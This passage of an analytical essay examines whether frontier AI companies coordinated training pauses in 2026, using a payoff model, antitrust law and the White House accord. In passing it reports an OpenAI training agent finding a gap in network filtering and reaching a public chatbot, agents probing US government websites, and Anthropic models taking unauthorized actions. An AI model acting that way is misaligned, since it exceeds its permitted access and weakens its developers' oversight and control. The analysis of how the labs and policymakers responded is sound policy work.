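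It looks like a cascade, in which each leader's statement made it safer for the next leader to speak. Musk is the best example, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, as Berkowitz notes. But the leaders had some warning. Altman had told *Fortune* the day before that he expected the companies to work out a plan together, and earlier that week he had told OpenAI staff that the company might slow down, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

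Nobody halted anything that day, and a company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace, even if it plans to keep running. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar point that night when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know that their support for slowing down was an attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

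The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, had made an earlier appeal in 2023, asking all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Most of the signatories were outsiders, whereas the people who spoke in September 2026 could have stopped the training themselves.

### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, eight days after the endorsements, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the company's network restrictions. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports.

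Accounts differ on when the pause began because it grew in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates it from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development on 25 or 26 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer.

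This was the best opportunity so far for a rival to follow with its own halt. OpenAI had halted publicly, and the leaders of three competitors had just said the industry should slow down. No competitor is known to have stopped training in response.

The payoff model gives some idea of how much OpenAI's halt should have mattered. Suppose the competitive penalty is 1 and one of five equal operators visibly halts. A remaining operator at the threshold still expects half of its three other rivals to halt, so it expects 2.5 of its four rivals to halt in total, up from 2 before the visible halt. The halting threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

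Rivals may have judged the danger to be below even this lower threshold. They may also have thought that the cause was a flaw in OpenAI's network, which gave them no reason to stop their own systems. An 11-day pause hardly sets a competitor back, so their expected penalty for halting may not have fallen. We can't tell from the episode which of these explanations is true.

The table lists the companies' known halts and delays from July onward.

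| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research use of advanced models with code or internet tools | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| July to August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Its own models' unauthorized actions |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run for longer | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
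| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that reached the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | Time for security and alignment work |

None of these involved switching off a model that the public was using. Anthropic did that earlier in the summer, when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. A government can evidently force a shutdown, though officials imposed this one on a single company.

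### Could the companies lawfully stop together?

Six days after the endorsements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one.

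Even if a court weighs the effects, it may not accept safety as a defense. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

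A company that decides on its own to halt faces little legal risk, because it has made no agreement with other companies. The four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed therefore differ in legal risk as well as in strength. Voluntary pausing under public pressure is fairly safe, a contract among the companies is the riskiest, and using a common auditor falls in between. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A law requiring companies to stop at a certain level of capability would remove most of the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

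The lawsuit shows how far this conflict reaches, because its evidence includes the kind of public statements that allow operators in a global game to count on one another. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

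A legal penalty for joint action also makes it less attractive to join others in halting. Suppose lawsuits would cost an operator d if all the operators halted together, and proportionally less if fewer did. Halting is then worth θ − c(1 − ℓ) − dℓ, and the threshold for halting rises from c/2 to (c + d)/2. With c = 1 and d = 0.2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though an operator that halts alone loses no more than before.

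The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration was hostile to the request and implied that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Congress could still pass an exemption, but none is known to have followed.

### The accord and the position in December

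On 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still in force, its president, Greg Brockman, joined Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House to sign the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility that its voluntary measures might later become law, but none of its reported terms requires a company to stop when another does. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

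The accord may even have made a joint halt less likely. A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. Companies that had hoped the government would signal them to slow down together now had fairly clear evidence that it would not.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a delayed release, but the passage from Amodei's essay that Rojas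 quotes refers to pretraining. Existing models remained available.

Amodei hoped to influence the rest of the industry by example, and he left room to delay further if safety work had not progressed enough by January. But he called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes and disputes that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

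By early December, no other company had announced a matching delay, though less than a week had passed. The leading developers were sharing more data about their pace and discussing limits on training, but they had not agreed on one that would make them all stop.

### Coordination, or something simpler?

A common shock explains the 2026 halts better than a global game does. By August every major lab had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies were training similar systems by similar methods and ran into similar trouble at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused that summer after seeing evidence about their own models, and neither needed to expect its rivals to stop too.

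These pauses still fit one part of the payoff model, because when an agent attacks outside companies from its developer's own network, the developer can remove the threat by halting alone. The halts were also brief and partial, which kept the competitive penalty low. This supports the idea that an upper dominance region exists for some dangers, but only for short interruptions to training. The companies might behave differently if the danger came mainly from competitors' systems, or if they had to switch off a profitable product for months.

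Imitation of a leader fits the statements better than the pauses. Musk and Hassabis spoke within hours of Amodei, and Altman promised to copy Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators. But when OpenAI stopped training later that month, no other company is known to have done the same. If the industry had a strong tendency to imitate, other companies should have visibly responded to that pause.

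Political pressure helps explain the timing of the September endorsements, which came 52 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. But the administration was pressing the companies to continue, and OpenAI's pauses followed its technical failures more closely than they followed events in Washington.

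Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to a commercial motive. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and the leading company gains the most from a rule that holds its rivals in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. But OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and Altman said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. These costs make it harder to dismiss the pauses as publicity, but they don't show how much each motive mattered.

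Several of these explanations can be true at once. Political pressure and concern for reputation change what a company gains by halting, so they can be part of a global-game explanation as well as an alternative to it. A halt reflects a coordination problem if the actor stopped because it expected others to stop, and would have carried on with the same evidence if it had expected them to continue. Italy's suspension of the vaccine comes close to meeting this test. Nothing the AI companies did in 2026 does, although Anthropic has promised to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, which would meet it.
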